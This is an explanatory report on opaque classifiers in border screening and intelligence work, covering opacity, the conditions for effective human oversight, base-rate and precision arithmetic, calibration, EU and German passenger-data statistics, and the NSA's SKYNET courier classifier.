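# Explaining and Overseeing Opaque Classifiers in Counterterrorism, Border Screening and Intelligence Analysis

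## What these classifiers do and who is meant to oversee them

Security agencies collect far more bookings, photographs, messages and satellite images than their staff can examine, and many use classifiers to pick out the ones that deserve a person's attention. A classifier is a program that assigns a case to a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. In machine learning, developers supply past examples and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them, so no one writes its rules by hand. The resulting classifier is often opaque, meaning that its users cannot tell why it gave an output. Agencies usually respond by having a reviewer, who is an officer or analyst, check the output before anyone acts on it. The protection this gives depends on what the classifier does, why it is opaque, and what the reviewer knows and has the power to change.

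### Four uses

At borders, classifiers rank travellers by risk. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the Automated Targeting System. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* describes it as a decision support tool that compares data on travellers and cargo with law-enforcement and intelligence data. Officers may carry out intrusive inspections of travellers the system marks as high risk, according to Just Security, a US law and policy journal. When two civil-liberties groups wrote the *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024), the public did not know whether the system used any machine learning. The groups argued that its secret targeting rules deserve scrutiny either way, which seems right because a traveller cannot contest a hidden rule any more easily than a hidden neural network.

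Face matching compares an image with a single stored image to confirm a person's identity, or with a whole database to find it. Mobile Fortify, a phone app, compares faces and fingerprints with agency records. CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that in February 2026 CBP signed a one-year, $225,000 contract with the face-recognition company Clearview AI for "tactical targeting".

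The public knows very little about how classifiers are used to pick suspects out of communications data, less than it knows about their other uses. Officials at the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, have said that it has used AI "for a very long time" in gathering intelligence. The ACLU and Brennan Center say that intelligence agencies want AI to help select surveillance targets and identify the people in intercepted communications. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) gives reason to doubt the more ambitious uses. It found commentators mostly pessimistic about predicting anything below the level of whole populations, which would include whether one person will turn to terrorism.

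Some classifiers have the more modest task of sorting material for analysts. In a 2017 project that Blanchard and Taddeo describe, University of Missouri researchers used a neural network to search satellite images of some 35,000 square miles of southeastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched human analysts' 90% accuracy and worked eighty times faster. Language models now do some of this sorting for text. FedScoop reports that ICE uses commercial language models, through the software company Palantir, to review and categorise incoming tips, and that these models were not trained on the agency's own data. A language model used this way is still a classifier, but it may return a label with no visible score or threshold. It can also give a fluent reason for the label, with no assurance that the reason matches the computation behind it.

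### From data to action

CBP's passport anomaly model helps officers find passports that may need a closer look. FedScoop's *Customs and Border Protection says AI model cards are ‘law enforcement privileged’* describes its model card, a short document on what a model does and how well it performs. CBP blacked out nearly all of the card, but one page lists the inputs: passport number, issue date, date of birth and issuing country. It also lists methods including logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, and association rules, which record what usually occurs together. CBP keeps a separate combination of these methods for each of 64 passport models.

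The weights and the threshold remain secret, so the numbers that follow are invented, and they cover only the logistic regression. Suppose a traveller's passport number belongs to a series that the issuing country introduced in 2021, while the printed issue date is in 2018. Software turns the data into features: *x*₁ is 1 if number and date disagree and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ is 1 if the birth date is unusual for that series. The regression adds up the weighted features,

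*z* = −6 + 5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂,

and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1,

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*).

An ordinary passport, with both features at 0, scores about 0.002. This traveller's passport has *z* = −1 and scores 0.27. The score can be read as a probability of forgery only if somebody has compared scores with outcomes.

The threshold is the score at which the system reacts. If CBP sets it at 0.2, the passport produces a flag, an output that marks a person, image or document for further attention. At 0.5, the same traveller walks through. A lower threshold catches more forgeries but also stops more honest travellers. The mathematics can't determine which threshold is right, so somebody has to decide how many honest travellers it is acceptable to stop for each forgery caught. Some systems give a score without turning it into a yes or no. ICE's "Hurricane Score" rated non-citizens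 from one to five on the risk that they would abscond while their cases were pending. ICE deployed it in 2019 and has since retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

After the flag, an officer examines the document, perhaps reads its chip and asks questions, and then lets the traveller go or takes some action such as a search, a refusal of entry or an arrest. Four quantities describe how well the whole arrangement sorts people:

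- The base rate is the share of all screened cases that truly belong to the category sought, here the share of passports that are forged.
- The detection rate is the share of those true cases that the system flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent or irrelevant cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct. When the base rate is very low, precision can be poor even if the other figures look excellent.

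Germany publishes unusually complete figures on how passenger data leads to police action. In 2024, airlines sent the federal criminal police 548 million passenger name records (PNR), the booking data they hold on each traveller, according to Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel*. Staff reviewed every technical hit and forwarded 89,982 cases to customs, the border police and other authorities. The German news site heise online reports in *BKA* that 1,525 arrests followed. Statewatch adds that more than 67,000 people were searched with no further action. If those searches came from the forwarded cases, as seems likely, staff had already reviewed the hit behind each one.

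These figures illustrate the route but are weak evidence about machine learning. The interventions heise online describes were based on matches with people who were already wanted. According to EU Reporter, the EU's Court of Justice has barred self-learning systems from this use of passenger data.

### Where the opacity comes from

The passport model uses logistic regression, which a statistics student can follow, but secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out why it flags one document and passes another. Other classifiers are opaque because they are mathematically complex, or because the people using them lack the training to understand them. Jenna Burrell drew a similar division in a 2016 paper on how machine-learning algorithms "think", and later writers have regrouped the categories. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) separates "accidental" opacity, the avoidable result of secrecy,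 bad interfaces or poor documentation, from the opacity intrinsic to complex models. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) puts power structures under "shallow" opacity and processing methods under "standard" opacity, and adds a "deep" kind that concerns the informational content of the data.

How opaque a system is depends on the user as well as the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that some systems are understandable in principle but opaque in practice. Training helps up to a point, but even a competent engineer cannot work through every connection and weight in a large network.

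A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For the passport it might read "mismatch between number and issue date, large contribution". Such a method addresses only complexity, and only partly. The model stays as complicated as before, and somebody has to check the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what the model computed. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a prediction from the opacity of the learning process, and an explanation of one flag does not tell a reviewer why training produced a model that reacts to such passports. An explanation method does nothing about secrecy, because the agency still chooses who may read the output. An untrained reviewer can also misread the explanation, as well as the flag itself.

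Interpretability, explanation and transparency are distinct. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. An explanation is an account that someone gives of an output. Transparency concerns what an agency discloses, and to whom. The passport model may be fairly interpretable to its developers, but it is hardly transparent to the public. A neural network with published code and weights would be more transparent but harder to interpret.

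A CBP spokesperson defended secrecy to FedScoop by saying that disclosure would teach adversaries how to evade the models and make them obsolete. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue against taking such claims at face value, since the officials who make them may also be hiding errors, bias or waste. They argue that even for a technically inscrutable model, an agency can usually disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices, and that error rates, including their distribution across groups, don't help anyone game the system. The last claim looks too strong for counterterrorism, because error rates for each of the 64 passport models would show a forger which one to copy. But Cofone and Strandburg also propose different disclosures for different audiences, and the risk of helping forgers doesn't justify withholding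 those error rates from a security-cleared inspector.

Unexplained AI and official secrecy often occur together. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a US advocacy group, calls the combination a "double black box" in its comments to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Meaningful oversight is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to detect and stop a wrong output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact definition, in which a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

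Causal power means the person can change what happens. The officer who doubts the passport flag needs to be able to clear the traveller and have that decision take effect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. Our officer should know which discrepancy led to the flag, which data the model lacks, how often such flags turn out wrong and what a referral will mean for the traveller. The officer also needs time to use this information, and ten seconds per passport is too short to use most of it.

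Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The remaining condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone affected. An overseer can fail this condition without malice. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if officers must file a report each time they override the system, some will let a wrong output stand because they doubt they could justify the override.

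On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an officer who lacks the power or the knowledge to stop a wrong flag is not morally responsible for it, even if the organisation chart assigns them that responsibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm but no means of doing so.

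The conditions are deliberately vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" varies with the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This second standard ultimately matters more, but an agency that rarely learns whether a cleared traveller was dangerous will struggle to apply it. The four conditions are easier to inspect and make it easier to see where to look when a review fails, but checking them can become mere paperwork. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that an auditor can confirm that training took place and that a stop button exists without learning whether anyone catches wrong outputs.

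A more basic doubt is whether people can supervise a classifier that outperforms them. Agencies often buy a classifier because it does some task better than people, then appoint those same people to supervise it. Reviewers may defer to it out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss something because the machine raised no alert.

Agencies often assume that human review is an effective safeguard. Just Security reports that DHS classed some of its AI tools as having no impact on rights because a human reviews the output, although that output may feed an investigation or a prosecution. In its January 2026 inventory of about 200 active uses, DHS listed 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", mostly on the ground that the tool only supports a decision. That label exempts a tool from stricter safeguards, so assuming that review works gives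 DHS a reason not to check whether it does. Mobile Fortify was labelled high-impact, but eight months after agents began using it, ICE still had no fail-safe, no appeal process and no finished plan for monitoring harm, according to FedScoop. By July, DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguard entries for its high-impact tools.

### Who needs to know what

One reviewer cannot do all the oversight. The officer at the desk can correct a single flag but has no way to notice that false positives for one country's passports have doubled since last month. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish between real-time oversight, which covers single outputs, systemic oversight, which uses aggregate data and can lead to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts.

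Developers, whether agency staff or contractors, are largely responsible for the systemic work. They need to know what happened after each flag, including those that reviewers rejected, and to be warned when conditions change, such as when a country issues a new passport series.

Reviewers need to understand what an output means and where the system fails. In an example from EPIC, an analyst submits a forensic sketch or a photograph of a look-alike to face recognition software. The software returns faces that resemble the sketch or the look-alike, and the person sought may not be among them. EPIC therefore advises staff to treat outputs as leads to investigate.

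The commander or policy customer both starts the process and acts on the finished product. In the intelligence cycle that Blanchard and Taddeo summarise, a decision-maker sets priorities, agencies collect, process, analyse and distribute material, and the decision-maker's feedback then adjusts the priorities. This person needs to know that a classifier contributed to the assessment and how far other evidence supports it, but has no use for the model's weights. They also need to know that demanding that nothing be missed will lower thresholds and produce more false positives.

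Outside overseers include courts, inspectors and data-protection authorities. According to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)*, EU rules on passenger data require an independent supervisory authority in each country and a data protection officer in each Passenger Information Unit, the national office that handles booking data. Outside overseers need access to records from many cases, including secret records. EPIC urged the US oversight board to ask what confidence threshold an agency applies, how often reviewers override the output, and whether supervisors read the audit logs. The override rate is useful but easy to misread, because a rate near zero could mean either that the classifier is excellent or that reviewers approve everything.

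Someone who is flagged needs to know that they were flagged, why, and how to contest it. Americans on the No Fly List can get confirmation that they are on it, but the government may withhold its reasons and evidence. The ACLU and Brennan Center write that people on other US watchlists, and travellers whom a risk-prediction system has singled out for extra questioning, do not get even that confirmation. FedScoop reports that when the US Transportation Security Administration began using a screening tool called "Answer Engine" in June 2026, DHS classed it as high-impact and recorded an appeal process as not applicable.

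## Working out what a flag means

An officer looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability can be calculated with Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, from the detection rate, the false positive rate and the base rate. The first two aren't enough because they measure how often the system flags people whose true status is already known, whereas the officer has to infer a person's status from the flag.

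### From error rates to precision

Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 travellers and the police are looking for 10 of them. Its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.1%, which would be respectable figures for many real systems. It flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 travellers, or about 1,000 people. Precision is therefore

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

For any screening system, the same calculation reads

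precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The top line is the share of all travellers who are sought and flagged, and the bottom line is the share who are flagged for any reason. Odds are often easier to work with. Before the flag, the odds that a given traveller is one of the 10 are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which raises them to about 1 to 111. An officer needs to remember both that the flag is strong evidence and that the person flagged is still almost certainly innocent.

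A flagged traveller in the example has a 99.1% chance of being innocent. The usual mistake is to think the chance is only 0.1%, because that is the false positive rate. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. A high accuracy figure makes the mistake easier to make. The system classifies 99.9% of travellers correctly, and a vendor could honestly advertise that figure, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.999% correctly. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%, or nine wrong flags in a million travellers, with no drop in the detection rate.

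### Moving the threshold or changing the population

The table uses the same million travellers but changes the other figures. The error rates at each threshold are invented, but any real classifier has a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed threats.

| Setting | Sought | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (90% detection, 0.1% false positives) | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
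| Lower threshold (100%, 1%) | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Higher threshold (60%, 0.01%) | 10 | 6 | 100 | 4 | 5.7% |
| Original threshold, base rate ten times higher | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 8.3% |

Lowering the threshold finds one more wanted person but adds 9,000 wrong flags. Raising it makes each flag six times more likely to be correct but lets four wanted people through instead of one. An agency that reports only its precision can therefore improve that figure by raising the threshold, while missing more wanted people.

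The classifier is equally good in the first and last rows, but its flags are right nine times as often in the last. When true cases are rare, precision is almost proportional to the base rate, so a tenfold uncertainty about how many sought people are travelling becomes a nearly tenfold uncertainty about how likely a flag is to be right. An agency can use past years to make a fair guess at how many people on a list of named fugitives will travel, but it has very little evidence for estimating the number of terrorists nobody has yet identified.

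An agency can raise the base rate by screening only the routes that sought travellers are likely to use. If all 10 sought travellers use routes that carry 100,000 passengers, screening them gives 9 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so the share of flags that are correct is the same 8.3%. But the system will miss any sought traveller who switches to an unscreened route.

Human review can also raise precision, because the flagged group already contains a higher share of real targets than the population screened. Suppose an officer confirms 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. Of the 1,009 flags, about 8 correct and 10 wrong ones remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%. This only works if the officer uses new evidence. If the classifier matched a common name and the officer compares the same name again, the officer will repeat the classifier's mistakes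 and the review will add almost nothing.

### Reading a score of 0.92

Many systems show the reviewer a score next to the flag. A score of 0.92 means a 92% probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that among all cases with a given score, the share that turn out to be true equals the score. An evaluator can check this by collecting many past cases that scored about 0.92 and counting how many were true. For a calibrated classifier, the count would be about 920 in 1,000. If it is 300, the score can't be read as a probability, though it may still rank cases in a sensible order.

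Some scores are not probabilities. A face matcher, for instance, typically measures how similar two images are, on a scale its developer chose. When a language model writes "92% confident", that figure is generated text and needs the same check against outcomes.

A score can also be an accurate probability for the training data but not for the airport. Sought travellers are so rare that developers often train on an artificial mixture, say half true cases and half innocent ones. A score of 0.92 can be perfectly calibrated for that mixture. It corresponds to odds of 11.5 to 1, and since the odds in the mixture started at 1 to 1, the evidence about this traveller multiplies the odds by 11.5. At the airport the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so the same evidence gives a probability of about 1 in 8,700.

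The correction is simple when only the base rate has changed. In the invented passport model, with *z* = −6 + 5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, the constant −6 reflects the base rate. If the agency moves the model to an airport where forgeries are ten times rarer, it should subtract 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, from the constant. The traveller whose passport number and issue date don't match then scores about 0.035 instead of 0.27.

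Changing the constant doesn't help if the meaning of the evidence has changed. Suppose the issuing country starts using up old blank booklets, so that thousands of honest citizens carry passports whose numbers and dates disagree. The weight of 5 on that mismatch is now too high, and the model will make confident errors about a whole nationality until someone retrains it. Recalibration, which fits a new curve from scores to outcomes, can make the scores correct on average but leave these errors in place. If passports from two countries are equally numerous and all score 0.2, but the true rates of forgery are 35% and 5%, the score is calibrated overall but wrong for both countries.

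A calibrated classifier isn't necessarily useful. A program that gave each of the million travellers a score of 0.00001 would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't distinguish between them. An agency needs a classifier that separates cases well and gives calibrated scores, and it has to test for each separately.

### One face against a large gallery

A watch-list search checks a traveller's face against a whole gallery, where a passport gate checks it against one photograph, and each comparison is another chance of error. Let *f* be the false match rate, the probability that photographs of two different people match. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. If comparisons are independent, *N* of them all avoid one with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, so the chance that a person who is not in the gallery matches at least one face in it is

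1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With a false match rate of one in a million:

| Photographs in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

Software that works very well at a passport gate can therefore be nearly useless for searching a national database at the same threshold. Even the 10,000-face list gives a false positive rate of 1% per traveller, ten times the rate in the main example, so screening a million travellers against it would produce about 10,000 wrong flags.

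The independence assumption is false in practice. All *N* comparisons use the same photograph of the traveller, so if that image is blurred or the face is a common type, many of them go wrong together. Galleries also contain siblings and repeated pictures of the same person. The average number of false matches is still *N* × *f*, provided *f* is the true average for the people searched. But because the errors cluster, most travellers face a lower risk than the formula gives, and a few face a much higher one. Someone whose personal false match rate is a hundred times the average has a 63% chance of a false match against the 10,000-face list each time they travel. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-recognition software, found that many algorithms had false match rates that differed by ten to a hundred times between demographic groups.

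Operators can raise the threshold to compensate for the size of the gallery. NIST compares one-to-many algorithms at thresholds where 0.3% of searches for an absent person return a false match. For a gallery of 12 million, by the formula, this is a false match rate of about one in four billion per comparison. At that threshold, the leading algorithms miss well under 1% of the people who are in the gallery if both photographs are good police portraits, but several per cent with badly framed pictures from an airport kiosk. An agency gets these results only if it sets its threshold that high. Software with no threshold returns the closest faces for every search, even when the person is not in the gallery.

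### What EU passenger screening found

The arithmetic so far uses invented inputs. The best public test of it comes from the EU, where national Passenger Information Units compare booking data with police databases and with fixed patterns. Staff must review each match before anyone acts on it. The European Commission (2020) gave examples of these patterns in its staff review of the system: a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose, or luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay.

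The Commission reported that automated processing picked out 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and that units passed 0.11% of passengers on to the police or other authorities after review. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. Drawing on this document, the Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) that at least five in six automated matches proved wrong. That is right for 2018, when reviewers dropped 84% of matches, but slightly too high for 2019, when the Commission's rounded percentages give about 81%.

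The German federal government (Bundesregierung) has published later and fuller numbers in two answers to parliamentary questions, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

| | Passengers | Flagged automatically | Passed on after review | Share of flags passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
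| EU, 2018 | not given | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | not given | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 cases (0.14%) | 89,982 (0.06%) | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 cases (0.14%) | 100,406 (0.06%) | 41% |

In every row, reviewers rejected most of what the machines flagged. Precision is still far higher than the 0.9% in the example, mainly because the base rate is far higher than 10 in a million. These systems search for wanted objects and everyone with a relevant police alert, whereas the example had ten people to find.

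The German figures don't prove that matching has improved, because the older and newer series count matches differently. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that 111,588 technical matches in 2019 left only 1,960 hits after review, under 2%, and attributes this low rate to similar spellings of names and missing dates of birth. In the newer figures, repeated matches for one passenger and flight count as a single case. The European Commission also warned that national statistics were not standardised and could not support hard quantitative analysis.

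The definition of a correct flag matters even more than the counting method. Of the 100,406 cases that German staff passed on in 2025, 76,204 concerned alerts for property. The Bundesregierung has no evaluation of what came of these cases or of the 67,059 property cases of 2024, so its figures don't show how many led to a search or other action. For alerts about people, officers in 2025 found the right person and acted 12,819 times. Most of these actions were checks, covert observation or establishing where someone lived, and 1,556 were arrests. The share of German flags that were correct in 2025 is therefore 41% if passing review is enough, about 5% if officers must have found and dealt with a wanted person, and 0.6% if only an arrest counts. The 5% is probably too low, since some of the property alerts must also have led to action.

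Figures from other countries vary just as widely. In Austria in early 2019, according to the digital-rights network EDRi, 7.6 million records led to about 490 hits a day and 51 confirmed matches in total, or roughly one confirmed match per 700 to 1,000 hits. Belgium does much better with smuggled goods. The Brussels Times' *Belgium made 80 arrests last year by analysing passenger data* (2026) reports that customs officers carried out 1,177 inspections based on passenger data in 2025 and found something in 526 of them, or 45%. Smuggled goods are common compared with terrorists, and officers can confirm or rule out a flag by searching a suitcase. The Belgian unit analysed 39.6 million journeys that year and sent out 4,087 alerts. Police made 80 arrests, two of them for terrorism.

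Belgium's figures also count journeys rather than people. According to the *Jaarrapport NTTC 2024*, the annual report of the Nationaal Crisiscentrum, which runs the unit, a return flight counts as two journeys and one traveller can produce several hits for several services. The report also describes how the results of airport checks go back to the unit, which uses them to tighten its patterns and database extracts.

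*The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) describes a de facto ban on machine learning in this system, so the figures are evidence only about list matching and fixed rules. Pattern matching is more like a risk classifier than list matching is, because it looks for people the police don't yet know, but it accounted for only 4,615 of Germany's 247,042 cases in 2025. The government doesn't say how many of those 4,615 survived review. The European Commission describes one success, in which a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin had a booking that fitted a pattern built from earlier arrests. This case shows that a pattern can work, but not how many travellers it stops for each smuggler it finds.

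The Commission also took the small share of passengers passed on, 0.11%, as a sign that the system was well targeted. But a system can flag few people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. The invented system in the main example also flags about 0.1% of travellers, and 99% of its flags are wrong.

### When low precision is acceptable

Agencies reasonably respond that they use flags only to decide where to look. If checking a flag takes five minutes, checking the 1,009 flags in the main example takes 84 hours and finds 9 sought people. Checking all million travellers would take more than 83,000 hours. On this view, a precision of 0.9% is excellent and the 1,000 wrong flags are acceptable. The European Commission defends the EU system in a similar way, arguing that manual review removes false positives before anyone suffers for them.

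The defence is sound but incomplete. At 0.9% precision there are about 111 wrong flags for each correct one, so the system is worth running only if the benefit of finding one sought person exceeds the harm of 111 wrong flags plus the cost of all the checks. That harm is close to nothing if a member of staff compares two dates of birth on a screen and the traveller never hears of it, but it is considerable if each wrong flag leads to a search and a missed connection. EDRi argues that official success figures leave out this damage to wrongly flagged passengers. The balance is worst where the response is secret surveillance or force, which is why SKYNET, a US programme that scored Pakistani phone records for signs of terrorist couriers, drew such criticism.

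The defence also assumes that a quick check can settle the question. A birth date can show that a passenger is not the wanted man of the same name, but a five-minute interview cannot show that someone will not commit an attack next year. A reviewer can only accept that kind of flag unchecked or reject it on instinct. Someone who rejected every flag in the main example would be right 99.1% of the time but would let all nine sought travellers go.

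The number of cases also affects how carefully each one can be reviewed. Germany's passenger unit had 100 filled posts in 2026. If all 100 staff did nothing but review, the 2025 caseload would come to about 11 cases per person per working day, which leaves time to examine each one properly. At the EU's 2019 rate of 0.59%, the same number of passengers would produce about 47 cases per person per day. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the high error rate on the basis that the human check works properly, but it never said how many false positives would be too many (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

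Wrong flags also fall repeatedly on the same people. If they were random, a traveller taking 20 flights a year would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one that year. A man who shares a name with a fugitive may get one on every flight, and a check that is a minor inconvenience once becomes a burden when repeated 20 times a year. An agency can fix this by recording that it has cleared him, if its rules allow it to keep the record.

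Finally, low precision is tolerable only if the system catches a high share of the travellers being sought, and the EU figures don't include a detection rate. If the system in the main example caught one sought traveller instead of nine, it would still flag 1,000 innocent people, and officers at the desk would see almost no difference in their work.

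## Testing a classifier when the truth is rarely known

An agency can count its classifier's flags and see how many survive review. To calculate the detection rate, it also needs to know how many sought people the classifier missed, which is hard to learn because nobody stopped them. A tester therefore has to find cases whose true status has been established in another way, run them through the classifier and judge how well the result applies to real use. This is much harder than testing a spam filter, because users see the spam it misses.

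### Very few true cases

Suppose an agency knows of seven past travellers who were the kind of person it seeks, and the classifier flags all seven. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be much higher. If the classifier misses a share *m* of such people and the cases are independent, it flags all seven with probability (1 − *m*)^7. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves open at 95% confidence:

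*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%.

More cases bring the limit down, but slowly:

| Known cases, all flagged | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The cases are often not independent. Seven members of one cell who booked through the same travel agent give a tester little more information than one member would. An agency can add older cases or borrow some from partner countries, but these may not resemble the people it is looking for now. It should at least report "seven of seven, miss rate possibly up to 35%" rather than "100% detection".

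The false positive rate is much easier to measure because innocent people are plentiful. If 10 travellers in a million are sought, a random sample of 100,000 will include about one of them, so a tester can treat everyone in it as innocent and count the flags. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there will be about 100 flags, and chance will seldom move the count by more than 20.

### Outcomes known only for flagged people

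In daily operation, officers examine the travellers whom the classifier flags and let the rest through. The agency therefore has outcomes only for cases that the classifier selected, a problem called selective labels. It can calculate precision from these outcomes but not the detection rate. Retraining the classifier on them can also cause it to keep missing the same kinds of cases. If it never flags families, the new data will contain no smugglers who travelled with children, and developers may conclude that there are none.

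Checking unflagged people at random reveals little about how many sought people a classifier misses, unless the sample is very large. In the million-traveller example, one sought person remains among about 999,000 unflagged travellers. Checking 10,000 of them finds that person with a probability of 10,000 / 999,000, or about 1%. For an even chance, officers would have to check half a million people. Finding nobody in 10,000 checks is compatible with up to 0.03% of unflagged travellers being sought, which is about 300 people. Since the classifier caught nine, its detection rate could be as low as 3%.

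Random checks work far better for common offences. If one unflagged suitcase in 500 contains smuggled goods, 10,000 searches will turn up about 20, which is enough for a customs service to estimate roughly what its classifier misses. Counterterrorism units mostly can't do this because terrorists are so rare. Inspectors learn more from each check if they concentrate on people who scored just below the threshold. They might check one in ten of those people and one in 1,000 of everyone else who wasn't flagged, then correct for the uneven sampling by counting each case found as 10 or 1,000 cases, respectively. But this helps only if missed cases tend to score fairly high, and a terrorist whose bookings look entirely ordinary will be in the thinly sampled group.

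Cases discovered without the classifier can also be used to estimate its detection rate. Suppose informants and foreign police identify 20 sought travellers, and records show that the classifier had flagged 12 of them. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The estimate is too high if informants mostly expose people with known associates and the classifier uses links to those associates to flag travellers.

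### SKYNET and labels made from suspicion

A watchlist entry or a surveillance order records what officials believed about someone. A classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce those beliefs and will score well in a test that uses the same labels. The best documented example is SKYNET, the National Security Agency (NSA) project that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The evidence comes from 20 slides from June 2012, which the news site The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015).

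The NSA team started with seven pairs of phone number and SIM card that belonged to known couriers. It wanted to find people who "behave similarly" among roughly 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan, using 80 features of movement and phone use. To test a classifier, the team held out each of the seven pairs in turn, trained on the other six and on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked whether the classifier could pick out the held-out pair. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With the threshold set so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary phones, or about 99,000 if applied to all 55 million.

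The team then added training examples and reported a false positive rate of 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones. It found these examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report might belong to a courier or to a courier's relative. Also, because the examples were chosen for their travel patterns, a classifier trained on travel data will probably rely on those patterns even if couriers don't travel differently from other people.

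With seven pairs, even the improvement is uncertain. Missing half of seven means finding three or four, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 10% to 90%. The false positive rate depends almost entirely on the score of the courier in the middle of the ranking, so a small change in that one score can change the rate a lot. The team's other measure, which averages one divided by the rank of each held-back courier, got slightly worse with the extra examples, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

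The test may have a more serious flaw. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes how it worked. On his reading, the NSA trained the algorithm on six couriers and all the ordinary phones, then tested whether it could find the seventh courier among those same phones. If so, the classifier had already learned that each ordinary phone was innocent, and the measured false positive rate would be far lower than the rate on new phones. The slides mention 100,000 phones for training and 100,000 for testing but leave unclear whether they were the same ones.

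The team also ran the classifier on all 55 million identifiers and counted how many of the top scorers the NSA was already monitoring. It found 21 in the top 500 and 6 in the top 100, while random selection from active Pakistani phones would have given 0.64 and 0.13. This is evidence that the scores weren't noise, but it shows agreement with earlier surveillance decisions, and nobody knows how many of those were right. The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide lists as working for Al Jazeera. A journalist who travels to meet militants may move much as a courier does, and if the NSA was already monitoring Zaidan, he would have counted as a success in this test.

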